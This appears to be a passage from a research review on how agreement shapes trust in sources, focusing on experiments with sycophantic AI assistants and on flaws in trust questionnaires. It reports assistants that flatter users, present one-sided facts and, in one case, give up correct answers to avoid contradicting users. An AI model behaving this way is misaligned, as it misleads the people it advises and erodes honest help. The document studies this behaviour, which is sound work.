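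### Agreement on something irrelevant

The defence is much weaker when the agreement concerns one subject and the rating another. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, had American participants sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and say whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four sources, and on the shapes they then learned who had been right. The sources were computer programs, but participants believed they were earlier participants. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one source sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%.

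The categories were arbitrary, so participants could only guess, and a source's agreement with them about the shapes revealed nothing about its skill. Participants rated each source's competence at the shape task from 0 to 100. They then chose whose answers to see in further rounds, believing their bonus depended on their performance. The experiment was run twice, with 97 and 101 people completing it.

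| Politics and accuracy on shapes | Competence rating, first experiment | Competence rating, second experiment | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% | 75 | 72 | 33% | 33% |
| Like-minded, 50% | 69 | 67 | 30% | 27% |
| Unlike-minded, 80% | 63 | 62 | 24% | 23% |
| Unlike-minded, 50% | 56 | 58 | 13% | 18% |

Shared politics raised the competence rating by 9 to 13 points, whereas a 30-point advantage in accuracy raised it by only 4 to 7. In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded source that was right half the time as more competent than the accurate source with different politics. They also chose to hear from it more often, although this difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment.

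Even if people with sound political opinions are sharper in general, that would justify only a small preference for like-minded sources here, because participants watched each source classify 20 shapes and saw the correct answers. A source with 80% accuracy is 47 times as likely to get exactly 16 right as one with 50% accuracy. Suppose a participant began by giving a like-minded source a two-in-three chance of being skilled, meaning 80% accurate rather than 50%, and any other source a one-in-three chance. After a source got 16 right, its chance of being skilled should be 99% if it was like-minded and 96% if it wasn't, which shrinks the difference from 33 points to three.

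Real participants can't have kept such a careful count, since their ratings hardly distinguished the accurate sources from the others. A forgetful person may reasonably rely more on first impressions, but that would explain the ratings only if shared politics were a better guide to someone's skill at sorting shapes than what participants remembered of that person's sorting. Competence ratings aren't probabilities, so one can't state the excess influence of politics in points. Still, it is hard to see how shared politics could deserve about twice the influence of the actual record.

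The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Marks and colleagues excluded participants who could not identify which sources were more similar to them, which removed more than a third of the first sample and nearly half of the second. People who pay less attention to a source's politics would presumably show a smaller effect. Participants also had to answer repeatedly who was "more similar to you" just before they rated competence, which may have made them think about similarity.

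### Credit for being right

In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) tested whether agreement still affects how people judge a forecaster once they know whether the prediction came true. On each trial, 25 participants in a brain scanner bet for or against a forecaster who was about to predict whether a financial asset would rise or fall. They then saw the prediction and the outcome, and won or lost a dollar. Some forecasters were shown with a face and described as real people, and others were shown with an abstract image and described as algorithms. Each had a fixed chance of being right, between 30% and 70%, regardless of how the asset performed.

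In other trials participants bet on the asset itself, and Boorman and colleagues used a model of those bets to infer which predictions a participant would have agreed with. After a correct prediction, participants were more likely to bet on a human forecaster if they had agreed with the prediction, and they gave the forecaster hardly any credit if they had disagreed. For algorithms, agreement made no detectable difference after a correct prediction, but after an incorrect one, participants were much less likely to bet on the algorithm if they had disagreed with it. They were more lenient with human forecasters in the same situation.

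When a forecaster's accuracy is fixed, people should judge the forecaster only by outcomes, and agreement should have no effect. But nobody told the participants that accuracy was fixed. They had heard that the forecasters, like them, were tracking the asset. If an asset has a 75% chance of rising, a forecaster who correctly predicts a fall was probably lucky, so it makes sense to give that forecaster less credit. Boorman and colleagues suggest that participants may have reasoned this way.

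That would justify some credit for agreement, but it doesn't explain why the credit depended on whether the forecaster was a person or an algorithm. Both made predictions in the same way and differed only in how the experiment presented them. Participants may have had a theory about how algorithms fail, or, as Boorman and colleagues speculate, they may have sympathised more with forecasters who seemed like themselves. The sample was small and the extra credit for people barely reached significance, so the contrast between people and algorithms needs more support than this study provides.

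### Moral disagreement and economic advice

In politics, it is less clear whether agreement on one subject is relevant to another. In *Disagreement Spillovers*, Bonomi (2025) ran survey experiments with about 6,500 people to test whether a speaker's moral positions affect how persuasive the speaker is about economics. Some participants read a passage for or against joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. Others read the same passage together with the speaker's view on abortion. Among participants who disagreed with that view, support for joining was 13 percentage points lower than among those who read the trade passage alone when the speaker recommended joining, and more than 20 points higher when the speaker recommended staying out.

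Sharing the participant's view on abortion did not make the speaker more persuasive. Bonomi found the same one-sided pattern with a tax proposal, which lost 8 points among supporters of adoption by transgender people when the speaker also wanted to ban such adoptions. The effect disappeared when the moral and economic messages came from different speakers, so it depended on what participants concluded about the speaker. An 11-point effect remained when the experiment described the source as non-partisan, which makes it unlikely that participants were simply guessing the speaker's party.

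A rational voter could have some reason to discount economic advice from a speaker who disagrees with them on abortion, because people's moral and economic views go together more than they used to. In survey data that Bonomi cites, the correlation between Americans' views on abortion and on government regulation rose from 0.05 in 2004 to 0.37 in 2019. The speaker may therefore have different economic goals from the voter. If the voter thinks those goals are opposed to their own, it may even be reasonable to do the reverse of what the speaker recommends.

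Bonomi's main argument against this explanation is that agreement had no effect. If a speaker's abortion views are unknown, a rational estimate of the speaker is the average of the estimates for one who agrees and one who disagrees, weighted by how likely each is. So if learning that the speaker disagrees lowers the estimate, learning that the speaker agrees has to raise it. If agreement and disagreement are equally likely, a 13-point fall after disagreement should be matched by a 13-point rise after agreement.

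In theory, the argument could fail if participants already assumed a 90% chance that the speaker shared their view. The matching rise would then be only 1.4 points (treating support as if it moved in step with belief), which a survey could easily miss. But people on both sides of the abortion debate would have to assume this about the same unknown speaker. They can't both be right, so this explanation depends on people mistakenly believing that most others think as they do. Bonomi proposes instead that a moral threat strengthens people's sense of belonging to a cultural group and pushes them away from the opinions they associate with its opponents. Either way, disagreement seems to reduce a source's credibility more than agreement increases it, at least on morally charged subjects.

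### Expertise or trustworthiness

The Yale group divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, but we mostly can't tell from these experiments whether agreement affects one more than the other. Kahan and colleagues put "trustworthy" and "knowledgeable" into one question, so participants couldn't rate an author as knowledgeable but dishonest. Marks and colleagues asked only about competence, and Boorman and colleagues used bets on accuracy. Koehler had scientists rate studies rather than people. Bonomi measured whether people accepted a recommendation, which they might have rejected because they doubted the speaker's knowledge, honesty or goals.

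Whether agreement changes a rational judge's view of a source's expertise or of its trustworthiness should depend on what the judge already knows about the source. If a professor's credentials leave little doubt about their knowledge, a conclusion that looks plainly wrong should lower the judge's confidence in the professor's honesty or motives. If the source has no reason to lie, as with a stranger sorting shapes, the judge should revise only their view of the source's expertise. We might therefore expect agreement to affect mainly trustworthiness when a source's competence is well documented.

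The abortion experiment gives some reason to doubt that people judge expertise and trustworthiness entirely separately. Its participants could read the researcher's qualifications, yet agreement still raised their ratings of those qualifications as well as their trust. UC Irvine's summary doesn't report how much the ratings of qualifications changed, so it's unclear from the summary whether they rose more than trust did. But Marks and colleagues' results show that agreement affects more than judgments of honesty, because their participants rated only skill at a task with no political content.

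## What agreement does to ratings of AI assistants

Researchers can instruct an AI assistant to agree or disagree with people and then let them talk to it, whereas to control what a human expert appears to believe, they have to invent a professor and a book. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used AI assistants this way, and their results seem contradictory at first. People put more trust in assistants that took their side than in assistants that opposed them, but when researchers made an ordinary assistant even more agreeable, its ratings stayed the same or fell slightly.

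### Assistants that take the other side

Much of the evidence that agreement raises trust comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which reports three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what the poster had done. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with an affirming or disapproving assistant. The table shows how much higher the affirming version scored on scales from 1 to 7. Performance trust is trust in the assistant's ability, and moral trust is trust in its integrity.

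| | Imagined conflict, style also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

These differences are all statistically significant but moderate in size. In one of the experiments on imagined conflicts, participants rated the same replies, but some were told that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those told that a person had written them rated performance trust 0.56 points higher and moral trust 1.09 points higher. Agreement therefore affected performance trust about as much as the author's supposed identity did, and affected moral trust less.

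The two-option calculation implies that one agreement should raise a rational user's rating of the answer much more than their trust in the assistant. In the live chat, agreement about a single conflict raised ratings of quality, performance trust and moral trust by almost the same amount. That looks more like a halo effect than an inference about reliability. The change in moral trust is easier to justify than the similar change in performance trust, because an assistant that condemns what a user did may have different values from the user's.

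If the Reddit readers were right about the imagined conflicts, the disapproving reply was correct and deserved the higher score, but participants gave it the lower one. Participants did not know the readers' verdict, though they had read about the same dispute.

The replies changed participants' views of the conflict more than their views of the assistant. Those who received an affirming reply rated themselves 1.03 to 2.07 points more "in the right" than the others did. Some people who received a disapproving reply had presumably accepted part of it by the time they rated the assistant. If so, the table understates how much lower people rate an assistant they still disagree with.

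The experiments had no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. In the live chat experiment, the affirming assistant endorsed users' conduct about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the experiment compared roughly the kind of assistant people already use with one that disapproved of what they did.

Naveed and Fain made a similar comparison for political opinions. Their 200 participants discussed three proposals, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same model. Participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default, by 0.52 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). Relative to the length of the scale, this is nearly twice the difference in the live chat about personal conflicts. The gaps in respect (0.78 points) and satisfaction (0.64) were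 even larger. However, participants changed their stated opinion about as often with both versions, after 36% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 38% with the default.

Disagreement can also make an assistant seem biased. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss divisive political subjects, such as gun control, with a chatbot. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, each participant used a chatbot that had no special instructions, validated their beliefs, or challenged them. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, although the validating one presented the facts one-sidedly. An argument for gun control would presumably seem fair to a supporter and slanted to an opponent, so a question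 about bias partly measures which side the rater is on. Participants in the experiments on personal conflicts also mistook affirmation for impartiality, often describing the affirming assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

### More agreement than the default

If people trusted an assistant more when it agreed with them more, an assistant that agreed more often than the default should get higher ratings. Naveed and Fain tested two such versions. The softer one began by affirming the user's view and raised any concerns gently, and the stronger one had instructions never to contradict the user. In a separate test, the default accepted the user's framing of a situation in 50% of its replies, the softer version in 59% and the stronger one in 72%.

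Participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the default on trust, respect or satisfaction, and the default had the highest average trust score of the four versions. With only about 50 people per version, the comparisons are uncertain by about a quarter of a point in either direction, so the sycophantic versions could still have a small advantage. The default's average trust score was also already 4.26 out of 5, which left little room for higher ratings.

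In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a much larger test in which the ratings had more room to rise. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger, or how much tax somebody owed. They first said which way they were leaning. For about two-thirds of the decisions, they then discussed the choice with a chatbot for around three minutes. One version of the chatbot behaved much like ordinary commercial assistants, and the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards.

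In the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised already supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. The instruction also lowered participants' ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points on a five-point scale and of enjoyment by 0.03 points. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, although that difference could be due to chance.

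These effects are tiny. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised usefulness by 0.18 points, nearly three times as much as the extra agreement lowered it. But with about 10,000 conversations, the study could have detected even a small benefit from extra agreement. The 95% confidence interval for usefulness runs from −0.10 to −0.03, which excludes any benefit. The average usefulness rating was 3.52, so ratings had room to rise if extra agreement had helped.

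Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already provide about as much validation as users want. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, and all of them raised more considerations in favor of what the user was leaning toward than against it.

Another explanation is that the more agreeable chatbot gave worse help. It mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often on tasks that had one. A rational user would rate it lower for that. Agreement may still have pleased participants, but too little to make up for the lost information. So the experiment shows how ratings change when a developer makes an assistant more sycophantic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because correctness changed as well.

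These results are also about usefulness and enjoyment rather than trust. Someone could find a chatbot slightly less useful without thinking it any less honest.

### Assistants that take no side

Comparisons with the default can't show whether users dislike disagreement or miss agreement. To find out, researchers need an assistant that neither agrees nor disagrees. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built one by generating a model's ordinary replies, then removing any validating or affirming language in a second step. They compared it with a sycophantic version that supported the user's views and a challenging version that questioned them. All three had the same instructions about tone.

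In one of their experiments, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. The test statistic in the paper implies that 25% and 20% chose the other two, a difference of 23 people that could easily be chance.

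People in this experiment therefore chose the sycophantic version more than twice as often as either alternative. The challenging version, which questioned people's views, was about as popular as the neutral one, which only withheld support.

When explaining their choice, people who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say that it gave the most useful advice.

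An earlier experiment in the same series found a similar pattern. In it, 391 people each discussed a personal situation with one version of an assistant, then rated the kinds of support it had given them. The sycophantic version scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for recognising their strengths and 0.54 higher for emotional support. The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was 0.07, which could be due to chance.

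But people don't always separate support from usefulness. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants rated conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. Helpfulness ratings can evidently include how a conversation made the user feel.

The neutral version was also less agreeable than the assistants people normally use. The researchers added the second step because models tend to be sycophantic without it. The experiments show that people prefer a sycophantic assistant to one with its usual approval removed, but not that they would prefer a sycophantic assistant to the default one.

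### Agreement, warmth and praise

Versions of an assistant given the same instructions about tone may still differ in how warm their replies feel. An assistant that supports a user's view will usually sound friendlier than one that withholds support, even if both are polite. On questions of personal conduct, agreement and validation also overlap, and the second step Ibrahim and colleagues took to make their neutral assistant removed both. The reasons participants gave suggest that they missed the validation, since people can feel understood by an assistant that is wrong or doesn't share their opinion.

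Naveed and Fain's instructions explicitly changed the assistant's manner. The accuracy-first version was told to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short, admit uncertainty and point out flawed assumptions without being asked. Both sycophantic versions were told to be warm and supportive. The accuracy-first version trailed the default by more on respect than on trust, which suggests that manner was at least part of the problem.

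Rathje and colleagues found that validation explained why people enjoyed talking to sycophantic chatbots, while the one-sided choice of facts explained why their opinions became more extreme and more certain. Validation would therefore raise a rating that mixes enjoyment with trust, even if the assistant's facts were balanced.

The best way to separate agreement from manner is to vary them independently. Sun and Wang (2026) did this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, with 224 people who discussed driverless cars with a chatbot. The chatbot always began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either gave only arguments that supported that opinion or continued to present both sides. Separately, its manner was either highly complimentary or neutral and professional.

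Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, using statements such as "The LLM agent's messages seemed insincere", with the scores reversed.

| | Complimentary manner | Neutral manner |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the user's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Kept presenting both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic when it praised them and more authentic when it was neutral. Judging by the standard errors, neither difference would be statistically significant alone. Only the contrast between them is significant (p = 0.033), so a larger study should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

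Sun and Wang describe this as a result about trust, but the link to trust is indirect. They used a statistical model in which agreement affects authenticity and authenticity affects trust, and estimated that the size of this indirect effect depends on the chatbot's manner. The experiment varied what the chatbot said and how it said it, but did not vary authenticity independently. Participants who already trusted the chatbot for some other reason may also have called it authentic.

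Participants' written comments fit the ratings. Of the roughly 56 people who used the version that both praised them and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". One person who used the neutral, agreeing version thought it agreed because "I was making good points" and not because of its programming, although it had been instructed to agree with everybody.

A rational user might react the same way. Praise suggests that an assistant is trying to please and may be copying the user's opinion, so its agreement counts for less. Agreement in a dry, professional style doesn't raise this suspicion, even when it is just as automatic.

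The experiments on personal conflicts had a similar result. One of them, with 804 people, used replies in either a warm, human-like style or a plain, machine-like one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that the warm style reduced the effect of agreement on moral trust by 0.57 points, though this only just reached significance. The 0.61-point effect in the table above probably applies to the plain style, since the effect of agreement was a similar 0.68 points when the next experiment used the same plain replies. If so, agreement in the warm style raised moral trust by only about 0.04 points.

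The style changed only how agreement affected integrity, which is closely related to the authenticity that Sun and Wang measured. It made no reliable difference to how agreement affected quality, performance trust or the likelihood of returning. Neither the integrity result nor Sun and Wang's would be convincing alone, but together they suggest that agreement improves an assistant's apparent honesty less when the assistant is obviously friendly.

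Manner can also affect trust independently of agreement. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the complimentary chatbot felt more like a social being to participants than the neutral one did. In their model, this was associated with a 0.16-point increase in trust in the chatbot's competence, on a seven-point scale. That is much smaller than the penalty for the accuracy-first assistant in Naveed and Fain's study. But participants rated the complimentary chatbot only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral one, so a larger difference in perceived manner might have a larger effect.

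A chatbot can lose trust without contradicting anyone. In Sun and Wang's study, the less agreeable chatbot, which kept presenting both sides of the debate about driverless cars, provoked more irritation and fault-finding than the one-sided version. They link this reaction to lower trust in the chatbot's competence, by an estimated 0.25 points. Some users apparently treat balance as a form of opposition.

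### What people could check, and what they were asked

In most of these conversations, participants had no chance to find out whether the assistant was reliable. In Naveed and Fain's factual test, the version that never contradicted users ended with 8.7% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the default. Yet people who discussed policies with that version did not trust it significantly less than other people trusted the default.

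The users can't be blamed for this, since they never saw the assistant give up a correct answer. But their trust ratings are a poor guide to how it would do on factual questions. The ratings also fail Jacovi and colleagues' test, which requires trust to fall when a model gets worse.

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had more reason to care about accuracy, because most of the 30 tasks involved real money and seven had a correct answer. They were more likely to ask to talk to the chatbot when a task had a correct answer, and less likely when it raised a moral question. Someone who wants help with a tax calculation has less use for encouragement than someone who has quarrelled with a friend.

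They also had less invested in their opinions. They had only just read about each decision when they said which way they were leaning, whereas people discussing their own conflicts were defending something they had done. Either difference could explain why extra agreement didn't please them. If the correct answers were the reason, extra agreement should have lowered ratings most on those seven tasks, but the published ratings are averages over all 30.

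Whether people rated an assistant or chose between assistants matters less, since the results from choices also conflict. People chose the sycophantic assistant over the neutral and challenging ones, but when Conlon and Schwardmann let participants ask for the same chatbot again or a different one, participants slightly favoured the less agreeable version.

Seeing several assistants may still help people notice sycophancy. Participants who used only one of the political chatbots saw the validating version as unbiased. In the choice experiment, where everyone used all three versions, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants who chose the challenging version were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. Some people may have preferred the sycophantic assistant while recognising that another was more objective. Participants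 chose which assistant they wanted to continue talking to, and they could do that without deciding which deserved more trust.

### Penalty or premium

Disagreement may lower ratings more reliably than additional agreement raises them, which would reconcile these findings. The table compares the main experiments, with the less agreeable version listed first.

| Study | Comparison | Did manner change too? | Were there correct answers? | Result for the more agreeable version |
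|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conflicts, live chat | Disapproving against roughly commercial level | Not varied separately | No | Trust up by 0.43 to 0.45 out of 7 |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first against default | Yes | No | Trust up by 0.52 out of 5 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging against sycophantic | Same tone instructions, but validation changed | No | Chosen by 54.6% of people |
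| Sun and Wang | Balanced against one-sided | Varied separately | No | Effect on authenticity depended on manner |
| Naveed and Fain | Default against two sycophantic versions | Yes | No | No significant difference in trust |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default against more sycophantic | Yes, more flattery | On seven of 30 tasks | Usefulness down by 0.07 out of 5 |

The results fit this explanation when the starting point is an ordinary assistant. People rated the ordinary assistant higher than a version that challenged or disapproved of them in both comparisons, and making it more agreeable did not raise its ratings in either study that tried this. A developer who experimented with a current product would therefore see ratings fall with more disagreement but not rise with more agreement.

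In the choice experiment, the neutral assistant disagreed with nobody but was about as unpopular as the challenging one, which suggests that disagreement wasn't the main problem. The experiments on personal conflicts had no neutral version, so their difference of about 0.45 points could be a penalty for disapproval, a bonus for approval or some of each.

A better summary of these numbers is that ratings rise with agreement up to roughly the level that commercial assistants already provide, and then level off. But this summary combines trust ratings from some studies with usefulness ratings and choices from others. No experiment here measured trust across the whole range of assistants: challenging, neutral, default, and more sycophantic than the default.

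It is also unclear why ratings would level off there. People may like only a certain amount of agreement, and developers may have already found that amount. Or people may judge every assistant against the ones they are used to, so they would rate a less agreeable assistant lower only until they got used to it.

The three-week trial offers a limited test of this second possibility. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood by the neutral assistant as the weeks passed, as they would if they were getting used to it. But ratings of the sycophantic assistant started higher and rose faster, so the gap grew. Each person talked to their assigned assistant only 12 times, and feeling understood is not the same as trust. Still, nothing in the trial suggests that people stop missing agreement after three weeks without it.

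## Why questionnaires mix trust with agreement

Most of the experiments on AI assistants measured trust by asking people to rate statements about the assistant. A rating can rise after an agreeable answer for several reasons, and the score alone doesn't reveal which of them applied. It helps to write the score on a single questionnaire item as a sum:

score = c + tT + aA + gG + rR + e

T is the user's judgment of how trustworthy the assistant is, and A is how closely the answer matched the user's earlier position. G is how much the user likes the assistant in general. R stands for the user's response habits, such as choosing high numbers whatever the question. The weights t, a, g and r are how strongly each of these affects the item score, c is a constant, and e is random error. In an ideal trust item, t would be large and a, g and r would be zero.

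Even with an ideal item, agreement could change the score. A user who is usually right can infer something about the assistant's reliability from its agreement, which changes T. A questionnaire should record that change, up to the warranted agreement effect. But a user who enjoys being agreed with may also like the assistant more, which changes G. The weight a covers any remaining influence of agreement on the score, for example when someone reads "I trust this information" as asking whether they agree with it.

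In this model, a halo effect appears as a large g on items meant to measure something specific. Suppose a trust item has standardised weights of 0.6 for T, 0.3 for A, 0.4 for G and 0.3 for R, and these four influences are unrelated. Random error then makes up 30% of the item's variance. Averaging twelve such items cancels most of the error, and Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of how consistently items measure the same thing, reaches 0.97. Yet only half of the variance in the average comes from perceived trustworthiness. Adding items can't remove the other half, because every item contains the same mixture.

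The same mixture makes the trust item correlate with other ratings. An item such as "The assistant agreed with me", with weights of 0.7 for A, 0.3 for G and 0.3 for R, would correlate with the trust item at 0.42, even though perceived trustworthiness doesn't influence it. Half of the correlation arises because the trust item depends directly on agreement, and the rest comes from liking and response habits. Psychologists use the term common method variance for the part that arises because the same person gave both ratings on the same kind of form in one sitting.

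Some of the evidence for existing trust scales may be inflated because people answered similar questions in one sitting. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), people read descriptions of AI systems, rated their trust in them from 1 to 7, and then used the same scale to rate statements of intention such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Statistical models that included trust explained more than 70% of the variance in these intentions. Trust probably affects intentions, but part of the relationship may exist because people try to be consistent when they fill in two similar forms a minute apart.

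### Habits, wording and order

Acquiescence is the habit of ticking "agree" regardless of the statement. It is unrelated to whether someone agrees with the assistant, and a person with a strong habit might endorse both "The assistant is honest" and "The assistant is dishonest". If the habit adds half a point to every answer a person gives, their trust score rises by half a point on a scale with only positive statements. The effect cancels out on a scale with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, because the researcher reverses the negative answers before averaging.

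Random assignment should give each assistant about the same number of people who habitually say yes, so this habit, called acquiescence, doesn't normally create a difference between assistants. But it does inflate the correlation between trust and any other positively worded rating. It may also be hard to separate from trust itself. *Who's a yea-sayer?* (Posten, 2022) used six studies to examine whether people who habitually trust others answer questions more affirmatively. If they do, a statistical correction for acquiescence will also remove some real trust.

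Naveed and Fain's questionnaire for political discussions shows how these problems can combine. After each conversation, participants first said how much they now agreed with the proposal they had discussed. They then rated seven statements, all positive about the assistant or the conversation, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The only trust item, "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM", came after items about whether the assistant had treated their viewpoint respectfully and argued persuasively. Thinking about their own opinion and how the assistant had treated it may have made agreement and the assistant's manner affect participants' trust ratings more. The order was the same for every version of the assistant, so it can't by itself explain the differences between versions.

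Placing the trust items first, or randomising the order, would help measure the size of this influence. Mixing in negative statements helps counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, but people sometimes misread negative statements, which causes a problem in the most popular trust scale.

### The scales in use

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) reports the work behind that scale. The scale has twelve items, rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, beginning with "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". In an expert review, HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the scale got credit for 46% of the steps on a checklist for good scale development. The developers tested people's reactions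 to words rather than to the finished statements, and they reported no test of reliability or validity.

*Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the survey was skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. A constant upward bias cancels out when researchers compare two assistants on the same survey. It matters more if someone takes an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that users trust a product, or if scores are so close to the maximum that they have little room to rise.

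The largest of these validation studies, *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), showed 1,485 Americans videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that either worked well or failed. The chatbot that worked well scored 4.57 for trust on the scale, and the one that failed scored 2.00.

The bad chatbot in the videos said, for example, that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Every viewer knew the right answers, so they disagreed with every error and agreed with every correct answer. The same scores could therefore have come from a scale that measured accuracy, agreement or both. To distinguish these possibilities, a validation study would need to include questions that many participants get wrong.

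Scharowski and colleagues also tested whether the twelve items measure one thing. A model with a single trust factor fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.887, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust reached 0.952, though it still missed the usual target on another index. They therefore recommend reporting separate scores for the trust and distrust items.

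The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, whereas the scale's developers had found −0.95. The experiment itself produced part of the −0.70 correlation, because the failing systems lowered trust and raised distrust at the same time. The averages, spreads and overall correlation in the paper imply a correlation of only about −0.47 among people who saw systems of the same quality.

People may really trust and distrust an assistant at once, for example by relying on its poems but not its references. But a habit of choosing high numbers would also weaken the negative correlation between trust and distrust, since it raises both scores. Positive emotions correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), and negative emotions more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). Scharowski and colleagues see this as support for two separate attitudes, but the same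 habit would produce this pattern, because it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones. They acknowledge that wording could explain the two factors. Reporting trust separately, as they advise, also means that the negative items no longer cancel out the habit, as they were meant to. Researchers can recover most of that cancellation by also analysing the difference between the two scores.

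*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also produced a three-item version of the scale, in which people rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. All three items are positively worded, so nothing offsets acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The researchers favoured items that correlated most strongly with the total score and with people's intention to use the system. An item that reflects general liking and response habits will correlate strongly with both, so this procedure can favour the items most affected by the halo effect.

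The short version of the scale includes no item about integrity, yet its scores fell when the researchers described a system with less integrity. They take this as a sign that the short version is sensitive to integrity. It could equally mean that the three general items measure an overall impression, which anything good or bad about the system would change.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust is designed to separate parts of that impression. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the 20 one- or two-word descriptions in the measure's current version. The performance part covers reliability ("dependable", "consistent") and competence ("capable", "meticulous"). The moral part covers ethics ("principled"), transparency ("candid", "sincere") and benevolence ("kind", "considerate"). The experiments on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases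 Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* used six moral items and four performance items based on this measure.

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) reports that when the scale was being developed, 92 people sorted 41 words into groups that matched its five dimensions well. But people can understand that "kind" and "competent" mean different things and still give an assistant they like high marks for both. Malle and Ullman report that the subscales often correlate above 0.50 and that analyses of real ratings usually find only two factors. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out that the scale was validated by having people sort words and read about robots' behaviour, so it may not work as well in real interactions.

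Subscale scores can change separately when people receive specific information. In Ullman's dissertation, information about an agent's kindness changed ratings of benevolence more than the other ratings. Because the scale could have shown a difference, it is more interesting that agreement raised moral and performance trust by similar amounts in the experiments on personal conflicts.

The table shows which items a user could answer after a single reply that took their side, without any other evidence about the assistant.

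| Item | Scale | Could agreement alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "Considerate", "kind" | Multi-Dimensional Measure, moral part | Mostly, since support for the user's side can feel kind |
| "Moral" | Multi-Dimensional Measure, moral part | Yes, if the reply shared the user's moral verdict |
| "I trusted the information and reasoning provided by the LLM" | Naveed and Fain | Yes, if the user reads it as asking whether the conclusion was right |
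| "The system is reliable" | Jian and colleagues, full and short versions | Only by inference, and one reply justifies very little |
| "Consistent", "predictable" | Multi-Dimensional Measure, performance part | No, but one reply offers no other basis for an answer |
| "Candid" | Multi-Dimensional Measure, moral part | No, since flatterers agree too |
| "I am familiar with the system" | Jian and colleagues, full version | No, but it isn't about trustworthiness either |

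A user can't tell from one reply whether an assistant is consistent, and if they have to rate its consistency anyway, they will probably fall back on a general impression. The Multi-Dimensional Measure has a "Does Not Fit" option for words that seem absurd for a machine. An option such as "I can't tell yet" would suit AI assistants better, because "consistent" does fit an assistant even when the user lacks the evidence to judge it.

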